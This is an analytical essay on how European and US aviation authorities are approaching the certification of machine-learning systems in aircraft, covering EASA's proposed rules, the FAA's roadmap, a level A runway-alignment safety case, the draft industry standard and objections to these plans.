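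The existing rules for small aeroplanes already require equipment to work as intended and to keep its risks acceptable. EASA justified the special condition on the grounds that these rules were inadequate on only two subjects, explainability and the ethics-based assessment. The special condition nevertheless made guidance on learning assurance binding on the projects it covers.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems in areas including risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Article 108 applies these to aircraft indirectly, by changing the law that governs EASA so that aviation rules must take them into account. An aircraft maker therefore deals with one aviation authority and does not need a second approval under the AI Act.

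EASA published its response, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA expects to maintain the current level of safety while helping innovation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the first of two stages. This stage sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The second stage will fit those standards into the rules for each field, such as aircraft design or air traffic control. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned the second stage for 2026.

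The proposal is not yet law. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses as of September.

EASA told Halldale that the proposal deliberately starts with limits on criticality and does not permit a safety-related system to keep learning in service. Developers may retrain a model on the ground and install the new version through a controlled change. They must also define measurable performance indicators and watch for deterioration in service.

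In the article where it objected to "black box" systems, the pilots' association ECA also said that human operators should remain the only decision-makers, and warned against giving AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical settings. Taken literally, this would rule out Level 2 altogether, since a Level 2 system decides or acts automatically under supervision. But conventional autopilots already fly most of a journey under supervision, so automatic action alone can hardly be the problem. ECA's better argument is that a supervisor needs to know when an automatic system is likely to go wrong. Pilots can learn a conventional autopilot's modes from its manual, but a network is harder to supervise because no manual can list every view that might cause an error.

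### The June 2026 draft

While those comments were under review, EASA proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, which covers the harder cases in Level 3. EASA notes that these include operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The draft is meant to guide exploration and does not make the autopilot in the hazard assessment eligible for approval.

It also covers two more kinds of AI. One is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training strengthens those that earn a high score. There are no labelled examples to audit. The score takes the place of the specification, and mistakes in it can be hard to see. For example, a landing controller that earns points only for touching down near the centre line might learn to turn violently just before the wheels touch, because the score doesn't penalise it. The situations the program trains on also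 depend on its earlier choices, so an auditor cannot judge the data without examining the whole training process.

Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and logic that engineers can read. EASA observed in its 2024 guidance that some applicants were returning to these methods because of aviation's safety standards. The methods work much better for tasks that people can describe in words, such as choosing a checklist, than for tasks like finding a runway in an image.

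The draft would confine ready-made language models to uses of limited criticality. This is consistent with the W-shaped process, because an airline that buys a general-purpose model usually cannot inspect its training data or repeat its training, so it cannot supply most of the evidence for steps 2 to 5.

### Credit for preventing accidents

EASA has also proposed considering whether a system has a net safety benefit, meaning that it prevents more harm than it causes. This would address a weakness in certification, which considers the accidents a new device might cause but gives little weight to those it might prevent. EASA accepts that some AI applications reduce existing risks in ways that conventional methods cannot, but insists in the same paper that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations.

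Suppose that pilots of small aeroplanes have ten serious landing accidents per million landings, and that the runway display would prevent four of them but cause one new accident, leaving seven. Refusing approval because of the new accident would be hard to defend.

The benefit would be hard to prove. With those figures, it would take about three million landings to have a roughly even chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen below ten per million. A thousand aeroplanes making 100 landings a year each would take 30 years to reach that total. Before approval, any estimate of the benefit would have to come from simulator trials and accident reports, and a maker has a strong incentive to interpret both optimistically.

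Any such credit therefore needs restrictions. It makes most sense where the aircraft can land safely without the device and where the people who bear the new risk also benefit. The authority should be able to withdraw approval if the expected reduction does not appear.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for frozen models. These regulations require a maker to show that equipment performs its intended function and that its failures do not create an unacceptable risk, whatever technology is inside. But there is no accepted way to show this for a neural network. Under the FAA's 2024 roadmap, the agency and the company agree on the evidence for each product in an "issue paper". The resulting requirements can become special conditions, which inform later projects.

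The roadmap starts with functions whose failure would have only minor effects and moves to more critical ones as experience accumulates. The FAA says harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible three to five years after July 2024. It expects its research on models that continue to learn in flight to remain at an early stage for more than three years.

The roadmap also set dates for more general policy. Drafts of a policy statement and a memo on what applicants should discuss with the agency were due at the end of 2024, and papers recording settled positions on particular uses were due in early 2026. The roadmap gave no date for advisory circulars, which would describe the evidence the FAA normally accepts from any maker.

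This approach lets engineers base the criteria on a real product, but it also creates uncertainty, which the FAA itself describes as a barrier to bringing products to market. A company may spend years on a network before it learns what evidence the agency wants, and outsiders cannot easily compare the terms agreed for different projects.

EASA writes of "human-AI teaming" at Level 2, while the FAA wants makers to treat AI as a computer program. The FAA avoids human terms because they blur who is responsible. In its view, AI can perform the functions of an autopilot but cannot be a copilot. I think the FAA's approach is better. A pilot who regards the landing system as a colleague may expect it to hesitate or ask for help in an unfamiliar situation, but a network will do neither unless engineers have designed it to.

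The FAA considers ethics more narrowly than EASA does, examining bias only where it affects safety. It gives the example of a pilot health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than for others.

### An argument for a level A system

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) shows what a safety case for the most critical functions, those at level A, might look like. The GE researchers describe a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They assumed level A to test the argument hard, after an earlier attempt with a level D system. The FAA sponsored the work, but the report is not FAA policy.

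The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each feeds its own neural network, which outputs the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A filter in front of each network blocks images unlike the training data. The flight management system compares the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

Paul and colleagues used a small public model as the network. Its developers trained it on about 179,000 flight simulator images, which they shrank to 8 by 16 pixels. All the images showed one runway from a camera on the right wing of one type of aeroplane. On test images the average squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night. Nobody would certify this model for an airliner, but it illustrates how the argument works.

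The argument rests on three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA have been exploring as an alternative for software that existing standards do not fit. A product is acceptable if its maker can show that it has all three:

- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the system to do.
- **Correctness:** the finished system meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions.
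- **Innocuity:** nothing in the system beyond what the requirements call for has an unacceptable effect.

To establish intent, engineers must show that the requirements are complete and testable, that the training data match the foreseeable conditions, and that nobody will use the network outside those conditions.

To check that the network is correct, engineers test it once after training and again on the aircraft's computer, using qualification data that the developers have never seen. This prevents the developers from tuning the network to the test. The separation also keeps the testers from tailoring the test to the network.

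Innocuity is the hardest of the three, and the FAA's roadmap also calls it the largest challenge for AI. Engineers cannot cut surplus parts out of a network as they can surplus code, so Paul and colleagues argue indirectly:

1. List every way in which the network could contribute to unacceptable harm, including a wrong answer to an ordinary image.
2. For each, write a requirement that prevents or contains it, either for the network or for equipment that uses its output.
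3. If every item on the list has such a requirement, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm, even though nobody has identified the parts.

To address the network's sensitivity to small changes in the image, the engineers require the training data to include all known natural variations that could affect the output. The network can also give a wrong answer to an ordinary image, and it cannot detect that error itself. The engineers handle this outside the network, by requiring the flight management system to announce a failure if all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row.

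The logic is valid, but its first step requires a complete list, and Paul and colleagues concede that completeness is hard to prove for real surroundings. The argument does reduce the problem, since an engineer who lists "wrong angle for an ordinary image" need not think of each image that could cause it. The aircraft's safety then depends on whether the protection works for causes nobody has listed.

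In this example, the warning may come too late or not at all. The three networks could share training data and all perform poorly at night. If two of them agree on a wrong angle, the rule about all three disagreeing does not apply, and no warning follows. Ten cycles can also be a long time. At 60 knots with a heading error of two degrees, an aircraft drifts sideways by about a metre each second. If the networks processed six images a second, the aircraft would drift nearly two metres before the warning. At one image a second, the rate at which the training images were taken, it would drift nearly 11 metres.

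The report's hazard assessment classifies loss of steering as catastrophic, just like wrong steering. A pilot on board can correct a hidden error once a warning reveals it, but with nobody on board, the warning only replaces wrong steering with loss of steering, unless the aircraft has another way to steer. Paul and colleagues present the redundancy only as a simple illustration, and a real design would need such a backup.

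The sample requirements are also incomplete. One requires the network to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway but doesn't specify how accurately, so the network's poor results at night would not clearly violate it. The report leaves open how to estimate a network's failure probability, how to test whether data are representative, and how to define the unusual images that the filter should block. Earlier methods could not answer most of these questions either. The three properties give an authority a good way to identify what evidence is missing, but they don't provide that evidence.

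### The industry standard

Makers of conventional software can follow DO-178C without negotiating each kind of evidence with regulators. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing the equivalent for learned models, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems and equipment that use machine learning, concentrating on models that developers train before use. Like EASA's framework, it follows the learned part from requirements and data through training to the version on the aircraft.

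Progress on a standard has been slow. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, reports that their joint committee began work in 2019 with members from industry, authorities and universities. By August 2025 the committee had published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, but not the standard.

The FAA supports the work, though it has worried that a draft put too little weight on evaluating the finished model. The committee's difficulty is understandable, since DO-178C could draw on decades of experience with software in service and no comparable record exists for neural networks in aircraft. A standard written too early might require methods that turn out to provide poor evidence.

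### What has been approved

Two systems were the leading candidates for the first European approval. One was a runway-overrun alerting system, which warns a crew that the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. The other was a traffic-detection system, such as Daedalean's PilotEye, which uses cameras to find nearby aircraft. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the overrun system might come first and traffic detection next, within 12 months. According to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, expected that a traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026.

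Neither forecast is evidence that an approval followed. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists its guidance, proposed rules and research, but names no certified product, and it describes AI assistance for aircrew as something industry is exploring. This is weak evidence because the paper is a summary of policy, not a register of approvals, but it suggests that nobody should assume either system is in service with EASA's approval.

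Both candidates are sensible places to begin because they advise pilots, who can often check a warning or look for the traffic themselves, and because an aircraft can fly safely without them. If PilotEye misses an aeroplane, a pilot who has kept looking for traffic is in roughly the same position as one without the system.

ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, is probably the nearest precedent for learned logic in the cockpit. The FAA considers the risk models in ACAS X a product of machine learning. But engineers can check the system's lookup table entry by entry, so it is a weak precedent for a neural network that processes camera images.

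### Objections to the plans

Some pilots consider the European rules too loose because the rules allow systems that nobody can fully explain. The pilots' association ECA wants AI certified to the same standards as any other equipment. EASA can reply that the permitted failure rates have not changed, that AI is still not allowed at the most critical levels, A and B, and that the A330 and the 787 flew with faults that nobody could fully explain. This reply is convincing for an advisory display, but it will be weaker if EASA allows AI at levels A and B before anyone has a good way to estimate a network's failure rate, because the extra protection would then depend on judgements about what is "enough".

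Makers may object to the cost. EASA's 2024 guidance has 283 pages, and the special condition requires a company to meet every applicable objective, including an ethics assessment that seems barely relevant to a system that finds runways. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the new rules, planned only a "light" assessment of their impact. An expensive process for harmless applications could also reduce safety in the long run. The FAA warns that undue burdens at low criticality would prevent the industry from gaining the experience it needs for higher levels.

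EASA sets more objectives, and more rigorous ones, for systems that have more authority or could do more harm. The conference paper applies the same principle to AI tools that engineers use on the ground. If somebody fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool may need no qualification. A program that suggests labels for runway images would be easy to approve if a person checked every label, but not if the developers relied on the labels unchecked. The principle is sound, but a small company will still need specialists to work out which objectives it can skip.

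The most serious objection is that authorities may treat good documentation as evidence of a good model. A developer can document the origin of every image, show that the data cover every cell of the operational design domain, and still have a network that follows rivers. Earlier criticism of DO-178C applies more strongly here, because carefully documenting data has no track record of producing safe networks.

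EASA's process also requires tests of the finished model, and the records have practical uses. Auditors can use them to find images that appear in both the training and the test sets, and investigators can use them to identify flights that resemble one that went wrong. But the maker still chooses the test images. An authority could reduce this weakness by keeping its own photographs of approaches to airports the maker has never used, and running the finished network on them. The maker would not see the images beforehand, and the authority would have to replace them after a few attempts so that nobody could tune a network to pass.
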